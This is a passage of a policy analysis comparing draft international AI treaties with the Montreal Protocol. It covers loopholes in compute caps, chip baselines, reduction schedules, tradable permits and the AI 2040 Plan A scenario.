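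Since then, a large share of AI progress has come from reinforcement learning and inference. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning was as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model.

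These figures combine the effects of reinforcement learning and of longer reasoning by the finished model. The MIRI draft's post-training cap would block much of the reinforcement learning on existing models, but the draft does not limit how long a finished model can reason. Epoch AI's index does not separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much of the extra 8 points a year would remain under the draft.

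The trend may not last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that companies said in early 2025 they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at that rate for only one or two more years. The index shows no slowdown as of November 2026.

Models are also getting better at improving their work while they run. *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how much AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, improved their results over two hours of attempts and feedback. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A larger share of the attempts also beat the previous best, so more frequent attempts don't explain the increase. If an agent learns this way without changing its parameters, all the learning falls outside the caps.

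The drafters' condition for controlling inference has probably been met. Testers at Latent Space judged that GPT-6 Astra can automate much of OpenAI's AI engineering. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged pieces of code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI reads this as a sign that AI is helping them.

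*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what could happen if AI systems did a growing share of AI research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. With the number of chips and human researchers fixed, progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That figure does not apply to a world with a cap on training, because the model leaves out the shortage of training compute that a treaty would create. But the model shows why a cap would not freeze the supply of research labour, since the automated researchers are supplied by inference, not training.

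This weakens the research restrictions. Automated research into better training methods would break Article VIII, but interviews with a few thousand people would not reveal it, and the monitoring of declared facilities is mainly designed to detect large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes rules that concentrate on pre-training and warns that agreements may later need to cover inference. The most promising approach it describes is to keep a model's parameters inside a secure data centre and monitor that building closely. That could work for a company's private model, but not for one that anyone can download.

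Inference can also produce training data. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, and a developer uses them to train a new model with 10 billion parameters:

writing: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 7.4 × 10²² FLOP

training: 6 × (10 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

More than half of the compute was used to generate the text, and the MIRI draft may not count that part. Learning from another model can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute.

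This omission looks like an oversight, because the draft seems to count text generation within reinforcement learning. The approved list would offer some protection above 10²² FLOP, but Aguirre's wider count is better here.

### Models from before the agreement

The MIRI draft exempts existing models from its main cap because governments cannot recall the many whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek-V3. That is a good reason to exempt public models, but it doesn't apply to a model that runs only on a company's own servers, such as GPT-6 Astra, which a government could switch off.

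Exempting private models is a choice about benefits. To enforce the 2023 treaty's ban on possessing models above its cap, governments would have to find copies of public models on ordinary storage devices, which is much harder than finding chips. A revised draft could treat private and public models separately, for example by allowing private models above a certain size to run only after the technical body had tested them.

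An existing model's abilities can also improve. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting an old model could make it perform much better on an important test, and they would have the technical body watch for this. It is unclear whether their research ban covers prompting. The commentary on Article VIII extends the ban to methods used in inference, but the article's own examples mention only training, and the definition of frontier methods excludes prompting. The drafters should say whether they intend to include it, because millions of people write prompts and no agency could supervise them all.

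### Small clusters and consumer processors

Every draft with a hardware threshold leaves the hardware below it uncounted. Under the MIRI draft, an owner may keep fewer than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere, as long as nobody combines them into a larger cluster, moves them to avoid monitoring or uses them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of all such chips but decided against it, because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the larger clusters.

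Studies of verification often leave out small clusters too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors need not intrude on smaller users. They add that even if a limit on operations is perfectly verified, whether it reduces the risk needs a separate analysis.

The main worry about small clusters is that many of them could be used together. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training across many sites could make this possible, in which case governments might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The MIRI draft addresses this with its ban on research into those methods and with the memory condition in its definition of a cluster.

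The number of chips outside the system should at least shrink. Article VI requires governments to track every new AI chip until it reaches a declared facility, and AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years. If the tracking works and chip lifetimes stay this short, most of the chips outside the system will be obsolete within a decade.

How much goes uncounted depends on the definition of an AI chip. The definition in Article II includes GPUs as well as NPUs, the small AI processors that manufacturers now build into many phones and laptops. Read literally, Article VI would require every new gaming computer to go to a monitored facility, which the drafters cannot have meant. If the annex meant to refine the definition excludes consumer hardware, new consumer processors will never be counted. The commentary suggests high-bandwidth memory as a workable test, since current AI chips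 have large amounts of it and consumer processors generally do not.

Consumer hardware matters little today but could matter soon. An H100 has only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs. With a threefold gain each year, in three and a half to four and a half years a single PC will be able to do what 16 H100s can do now. With a tenfold gain each year, it will take about two years. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their study and call for further research on whether these chips could be used for violations.

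Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They rely on the research ban to keep these machines harmless. If the ban failed, governments would have to choose between adopting surveillance that they reject and keeping an agreement that no longer prevented dangerous training.

### Authorised exceptions

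The last and most deliberate omission comes from the technical body's exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The body could allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or presume approval for a class of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft limits neither the size nor the number of a country's exempt training runs. Two countries could therefore obey the same cap while one did far more large-scale training than the other. Exempt projects would also keep large clusters running and experienced teams in practice, which could make it easier for a government to leave the agreement and resume frontier development.

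The caps would also cover military and intelligence sites, but the draft allows for less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may consider this unfair. Inspectors would also have the least access at the sites where a government could most easily keep a project secret.

The case for some exceptions is still strong. A system that reads medical scans or steers a car could save many lives without being able to do much else, but it cannot be distinguished from a general-purpose model of the same size by counting operations. The technical body could tell them apart by testing each exempt model for general abilities during training and again before release. The draft already lets the body run such tests but does not require them for an exception.

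## Baselines and schedules compared with the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol sets a yearly limit for each country, based on what the country made and used in 1986, and lowers that limit on fixed dates. It has no rule about the size of a single factory or shipment. Neither AI treaty text limits how much computing a country may have, and neither has a baseline or a schedule of cuts.

### How the 1987 Protocol works

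The Protocol's negotiators wanted to control CFCs, used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. All these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, but some do far more damage per tonne than others. The original text, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), therefore gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, an estimate of the damage one tonne does compared with one tonne of CFC-11.

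| Group | Chemical | Ozone-depleting potential |
|---|---|---|
| I | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-114 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 |
| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 |
| II | Halon-1211 | 3.0 |
| II | Halon-2402 | 6.0 |
| II | Halon-1301 | 10.0 |

To find its total for a group, a country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its potential and adds the results. Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986:

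(100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 weighted tonnes

That figure is the country's baseline, and every later limit is a percentage of it.

| Yearly limit from | Share of the 1986 level | Limit in the example (weighted tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 140 |
| July 1993 | 80% | 112 |
| July 1998 | 50% | 70 |

The country chooses which chemical to cut. It could go from 140 to 112 by cutting 28 tonnes of CFC-11 or 35 tonnes of CFC-113, because 35 × 0.8 is also 28. Under the last limit, it could keep all its CFC-113 if it cut CFC-11 to 30 tonnes.

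The Protocol gave halons a separate total, which it froze at the 1986 level from January 1992 but did not cut. If CFCs and halons had shared a total, a country that gave up 10 tonnes of halon-1301 could have used 100 more tonnes of CFC-11.

The Protocol limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 140 weighted tonnes, imports 20 and exports 60 has consumed 100. When parties trade with each other, each tonne counts towards consumption once, in the country that keeps it. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If all 60 tonnes in the example went to non-parties, the country's consumption would be 160.

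The production limits are slightly looser. A country could exceed them by 10% of its 1986 level, or 15% from 1998, to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party.

The Protocol's baseline year, 1986, had already ended when governments signed in September 1987, so nobody could get a larger allowance by raising production before the limits began. The one exception was for factories already under construction or contracted for. A country could add their output to its 1986 figure if it finished them by the end of 1990 and its consumption stayed below 0.5 kg per person.

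### Adjustments and the delay for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol included a process for revising its numbers. Expert panels would review the evidence in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and the parties could then change the ozone-depleting potentials or make deeper cuts. If they tried and failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision would normally take effect after six months and bind every party, including those that had voted against it.

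The 50% cut, by contrast, would happen automatically unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to change it.

In practice, the parties made the schedule stricter. Less than three years after signing, they replaced a plan to halve CFCs with a plan to eliminate them. The 1990 adjustments, included in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, replaced the cuts planned for 1993 and 1998. The new schedule moved the 50% limit forward to January 1995 and ended nearly all production and consumption of these CFCs in 2000.

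Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg per person could delay each step by ten years. Their baseline was their average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. For a country of 100 million people, 0.3 kg per person is 30,000 weighted tonnes. If the country's consumption averaged 20,000 tonnes in those three years, its limit would be 20,000 from July 1999, 16,000 from July 2003 and 10,000 from July 2008. The parties later added a matching baseline for production, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

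These baseline years were still in the future when governments signed, so a developing country could raise its later allowance by using more CFCs in the mid-1990s. The per-person ceiling limited how much it could gain this way.

### What the AI drafts have in common with it

Like the Protocol, the MIRI draft uses a common unit, requires regular reporting and limits trade with countries that don't join. The table compares both treaty texts with the Protocol's original 1987 text.

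| Feature | Montreal Protocol | MIRI draft | 2023 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes × ozone-depleting potential | H100-equivalents for chips, FLOP for training | FLOP |
| Limits apply to | Each country's yearly total | Each training run and each unregistered cluster | Each AI system |
| Reference year | 1986 | None | None |
| Scheduled cuts | To 80%, then 50% | None | None |
| Reporting | Yearly | Chip register updated at least every 90 days | States report hardware, at no set interval |
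| Trade with non-parties | Ban on importing the chemicals from them | Presumption against selling them AI chips or chip-making equipment | No rule on hardware |
| Delay for developing countries | Ten years | None | None |
| Changes to the numbers | Two-thirds majority as a last resort | Either the United States or China can block them | Yearly review, with no voting rule |

The Protocol's trade rules put pressure on non-parties mainly by taking away their export markets, while the MIRI draft's rules would do so by taking away their supply of AI chips. The draft would also require approval for selling them other advanced chips, which it defines as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips will give countries a reason to join.

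Under the MIRI draft, a company in a non-party state could still rent chips in a member country over the internet. Scher and colleagues accept this because inspectors would monitor those chips, but they say members could ban such rentals if necessary. The Protocol's negotiators faced a similar question about goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as some electronics. They gave the parties five years to decide whether restricting imports of those goods was feasible.

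Under the Protocol, the parties could allow imports from a non-party if they found that it fully complied with the rules and it had submitted data to prove it. A similar exemption would be useful in the MIRI draft because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic status might prevent it from joining. Scher and colleagues suggest a side agreement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As written, however, the draft sets a presumption against selling chip-making equipment to any non-party, which would include Taiwan. The exemption would lift that presumption if Taiwan complied.

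To enter into force, the Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. Any two states could bring the 2023 treaty into force, even if neither had any AI chips. A better test would require the members to hold two-thirds of the world's AI chip capacity, which negotiators could measure in H100-equivalents.

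### A limit for each run or for each country

The Protocol limits national totals because damage to the ozone layer adds up. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same harm whichever country releases it, and whether it is released all at once or in a thousand small amounts. The draft AI agreements are mainly meant to prevent anyone from training one extremely capable model. A thousand weak models don't add up to a superintelligence, so a limit on each training run suits that purpose better than a limit on each country's total.

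Applying the Protocol's method to chips shows why a national total couldn't replace the training cap. Suppose a country has a million H100s and 200,000 B200s, each worth about 2.275 H100s:

(1,000,000 × 1) + (200,000 × 2.275) = 1,455,000 H100-equivalents

A country that started with 1,455,000 chips would have 1,164,000 after a cut to 80% and 727,500 after a cut to 50%. Under the MIRI drafters' usual assumptions, the full set could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 minutes, and the remaining half would need 23 minutes.

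National totals would still limit things that a cap on individual training runs does not. Under the MIRI draft, a country could, with approval, do a thousand training runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP each. The total would be 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than xAI used to train Grok 4. The country could also run any number of existing models to do research. If it left the agreement, the size of its chip stock would largely determine how fast it could resume large-scale training. An agreement could reasonably include both limits.

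A national baseline would be much harder to set for chips than for CFCs, because computing capacity is growing so quickly. The Protocol's freeze began about three years after its reference year. The world's capacity for 8-bit operations recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in one year, and at that rate it would grow almost eighteenfold in three. A country whose capacity grew at the same pace would have to switch off about 94% of it to comply. Using the current year as the baseline would avoid that cut but would give companies a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the count.

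The Protocol also limits a yearly flow, but chips remain usable for years. If a country stopped buying chips, its "consumption" by the Protocol's formula would fall to zero, but it could keep training models on the chips it had. A chip agreement would need to limit the installed stock, or limit new production and wait for old chips to wear out.

### Weighting by speed or by harm

H100-equivalents and the Montreal Protocol's ozone-depleting potentials both convert different products into a common unit. Ozone-depleting potential estimates the harm a chemical does, but the H100-equivalent measures only how fast a chip can calculate, so a chip used to forecast the weather counts the same as an equally fast chip used to train a frontier model.

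The closest thing to a harm weight in a compute rule was the lower reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. In effect, it counted each operation on biological data a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. The MIRI draft similarly sets its limit for training existing models further at a tenth of its limit for new ones, as if each operation on an existing model were ten times as dangerous.

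Weights for AI would be far less reliable than the ones in the Protocol. A tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage now as it did in 1986, but an operation can produce more capability each year as training methods improve. The technical body in the MIRI draft could partly correct for this by assigning a weight to each technique on its approved list. If a new method needed half as many operations to reach the same test scores, each operation using it would count double. Inspectors would have to agree on the tests, and measurement errors would make the weights inaccurate. But this might still work better than repeatedly changing the cap, because it would affect only the runs that used the better method.

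### What the drafts have instead of a schedule

The 2023 treaty relies on its yearly review conference to adjust the thresholds. Miotti expects the parties to lower them over time, but the treaty sets no amounts for the reductions and no voting procedure.

Another article of the 2023 treaty lets an international agency adjust the thresholds. The agency could lift the Moratorium Threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. However, the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, and it is unclear who could change the threshold until the agency exists.

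Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would lower the threshold as methods improved. The panel resembles the Protocol's scientific reviews, but their white paper doesn't set dates or percentages for the cuts.

The deadlines in the MIRI draft are for finding chips. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster and move it to a declared facility. Scher and colleagues also suggest phasing this in by size, starting with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and moving to those above 10,000 in the next 30. *If Anyone Builds It* has the same optional schedule, and an appendix to the MIRI draft has another schedule.

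| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Article V | Optional phasing | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100,000 | Day 120 | Day 10 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Day 120 | Day 40 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 120 | No date given | Day 10 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 120 | No date given | Day 100 |
| 16 to 100 | Day 120 | No date given | Year 2 |

The dates in the appendix closely match the time that the smallest cluster in each band would need to reach the training cap. For example, 1,000 H100s would take 12 days and 100 would take 117. But larger clusters in the same band would be much faster. An owner with 900 H100s could finish a prohibited run in 13 days, well before the registration deadline on day 100.

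Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find, but Scher and colleagues point out that a phased search could give states more time to hide chips. They compare the phased search to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

After the search, the limits would stay fixed until somebody changed them. In an emergency, the technical body could change the cluster size, the FLOP thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days. Any lasting change would need the Executive Council's approval, which either the United States or China could block. The Council would also control amendments to the treaty, which would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed. Other countries could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three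 years.

The need for consensus protects the limits against pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues say, but it makes tightening them just as hard. If the United States and China couldn't agree on a lower cap, the limit would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP while better training methods made the models it allowed more capable.

Following the example of the Protocol's 50% cut, the cap could fall by a set factor each year unless both countries agreed to stop it. If that factor were three, matching the yearly improvement in training methods that the drafters cite, the cap would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. If the ban on research worked and methods stopped improving, the Council could suspend the cuts. Either country could veto a suspension, so the veto would keep the agreement strict, as the drafters intend.

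The MIRI draft comes closest to a Protocol-style total in Article VI, which lets the Executive Council limit the world's annual production of AI chips. The limit is meant to stop countries from building enough capacity to leave the agreement and develop superintelligence quickly. It should allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion", but the draft gives no figure, reference year or national shares.

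The production limit also has no stated unit, which could be a serious gap. If factories replaced every H100 with a B200, the chip count would stay the same but capacity would more than double, so the limit should be in H100-equivalents. A possible starting figure is a fifth of installed capacity each year. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, that is enough to replace the old ones, and anything above it is expansion.

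### The precedents for numerical limits

Scher and colleagues take their precedents for numerical limits from arms control:

- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons.
- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ones.
- The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side had to remove more than 4,000 warheads.

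The test ban is the closest match to a training cap. It limited the size of each explosion but not how often either country could test. It was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads, much as a training cap would hinder the development of more capable models. Scher and colleagues argue that a training cap would also make a developer less likely to cross a dangerous level of capability by accident.

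The naval treaty and START are precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. Both also limited national totals, which the MIRI draft doesn't do. The naval treaty capped each new capital ship at 35,000 tons, a per-unit limit like the training cap. It also capped the combined tonnage of each navy's capital ships, as the Protocol caps national totals, at 525,000 tons for the United States and 315,000 for Japan. START spread its reductions over seven years in three stages.

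The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for a schedule than the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues cite it for its inspections, and Miotti lists it among the sources for the 2023 treaty. States had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous chemical weapons within three years of the convention taking effect, 20% within five, 45% within seven and the rest within ten. Like chips, these weapons were a stock that governments had to declare and inspectors could count. Negotiators who wanted to reduce the number of AI chips could copy this schedule more easily than the Protocol's limits on yearly consumption.

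The MIRI draft mentions the Montreal Protocol only once, among its precedents for Article V. Scher and colleagues point out that after the US ratified the Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances. They use this to show that governments can make private companies follow an international agreement. They don't discuss the Protocol's weights, baseline or schedule. They caution that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt such a measure, not that it will work for AI.

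The omission is understandable because the drafters want to stop dangerous training as soon as the agreement takes effect, while the Protocol was designed to reduce a harm gradually. A ten-year delay for developing countries would be especially dangerous in an AI treaty, because a developer could move to one of those countries to train. But a delay could be reasonable for limits on total chip capacity, as long as the training cap and inspections applied everywhere from the start.

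### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to limiting computing power by country in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries could buy limited amounts, and countries in the lowest tier, including China, could buy almost none.

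The standard allocation for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. TPP is the performance measure in American export rules. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the allocation allowed about 49,900 H100s. Smaller orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count toward the allocation. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

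Like the Protocol, the rule gave countries a total allocation in a weighted unit. But it had no baseline, so India and Switzerland, both in the middle tier, had the same standard allocation even though India has more than 150 times as many people. The rule also limited only imports, so a country could make as many of its own chips as it liked. Most importantly, one government imposed the rule on the others and accepted no limit on its own computing. Negotiators could reuse the unit and the arithmetic, but other countries would be unlikely to accept the same terms in a treaty.

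### Percentage caps on research computing

The AI Futures Project's proposals also set percentage limits, but these apply to each company's computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen consider a 15% cap on the share of its computing that a company uses for research into more capable AI. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In an intelligence explosion, capability would rise rapidly as AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more lasting agreement.

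Dean and Larsen's proposal weights computing by its purpose, which is closer to the Montreal Protocol's ozone weights than counting H100-equivalents alone. An hour on a chip counts towards the cap if it goes to capabilities research, but not if it goes to serving customers. They count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer, and admit that many cases are borderline. To discourage cheating, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had left out of the capabilities total.

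The percentage applies to a total that keeps growing. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and uses 66% of them for capabilities research. A 15% cap would cut that from 660,000 to 150,000. If the company's capacity then grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, research would return to its old level after about a year and a half and exceed a million H100-equivalents after two years. A Protocol-style cap, set at a percentage of what the company used in a fixed year, would not rise as its capacity grew.

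An earlier proposal for the United States by Lifland and colleagues sets minimum shares of a company's computing for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes openly, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would measure how capable the leading models were and adjust the percentages, which resembles the Protocol's use of scientific reviews. Another option in the proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

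### Tradable permits

Some proposals would let companies buy and sell their allowances. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) uses the example of the European Union, which capped emissions in 2005 and let companies trade permits under the cap. Regulators first issued too many permits and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. Selling AI permits could also raise money for computing and auditing in poorer countries.

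*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar market to reduce AI's energy use, rather than to prevent superintelligence. The market is also meant to help universities and small companies, which cannot afford the computing that large companies buy.

The Montreal Protocol allowed limited trading. Countries that had produced less than 25,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could transfer production to one another if their total production did not exceed their combined limits. These transfers did not add to the damage to the ozone layer, because the damage did not depend on which country produced the chemicals.

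Trading permits for AI training could make a large difference to risk, even if total compute stayed the same. If ten companies each had permits for 10²⁶ FLOP of training a year, one of them could buy the rest and do a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The resulting model could be more dangerous than any of the ten smaller ones. A market in training permits would therefore need a separate cap on each run.

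### The rising cap in Plan A

The most detailed schedule for computing is in AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says countries would first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training. After long negotiations, they would resume training under rules that required companies to share their algorithms.

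Plan A's cap on chips rises every year. According to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, member countries would limit growth in robot and chip production to "only" fourfold a year and would trade permits under the cap. In 2032 the American cap would be 5 billion H100-equivalents, more than 3,000 times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre today.

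Growth would slow later in the plan. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that total computing would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The first increase works out to about 4.6-fold a year and the second to about 1.9-fold.

The plan would let computing grow, on the grounds that this would help safety research and that a complete halt might collapse within a decade or so. Forethought objects that the extra chips would make a collapse much more dangerous. It cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

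The LessWrong reviewer is less worried about speed because people might by then know much more about making AI systems safe, which could matter more than how quickly the explosion happened. That is possible, but the extra knowledge is far less certain than the extra chips. Plan A would reduce the danger by placing new data centres where the rival power could seize or destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The MIRI draft would require a country that withdraws to hand over or disable all its large clusters during a twelve-month notice period. Both safeguards would have to work in the middle of a crisis, whereas a limit on chip production, such as the one the MIRI draft leaves blank, would reduce the danger in advance.

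Plan A also raises the question of national shares, which the AI treaty texts do not set. The reviewer expects this to be the hardest part to negotiate. Because China leads in robots, the United States would object to shares based on what each country already has, while shares based on population would reduce China's lead. The positions would probably be reversed for chips, because the United States has far more computing power. It would gain from a baseline like the Protocol's, while China would do better with equal shares per person. Negotiators might be able to trade a concession on robots for one on chips.

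An AI agreement would also need a way to make later decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A as only half a deal, because the plan details how countries would monitor each other's computing but has no real procedure for deciding what to ban. The Montreal Protocol's procedure gave large consumers more influence without giving any one country a veto. If votes on AI depended on computing capacity, the United States might hold such a large share that no majority was possible without it, and China would have little reason to agree.
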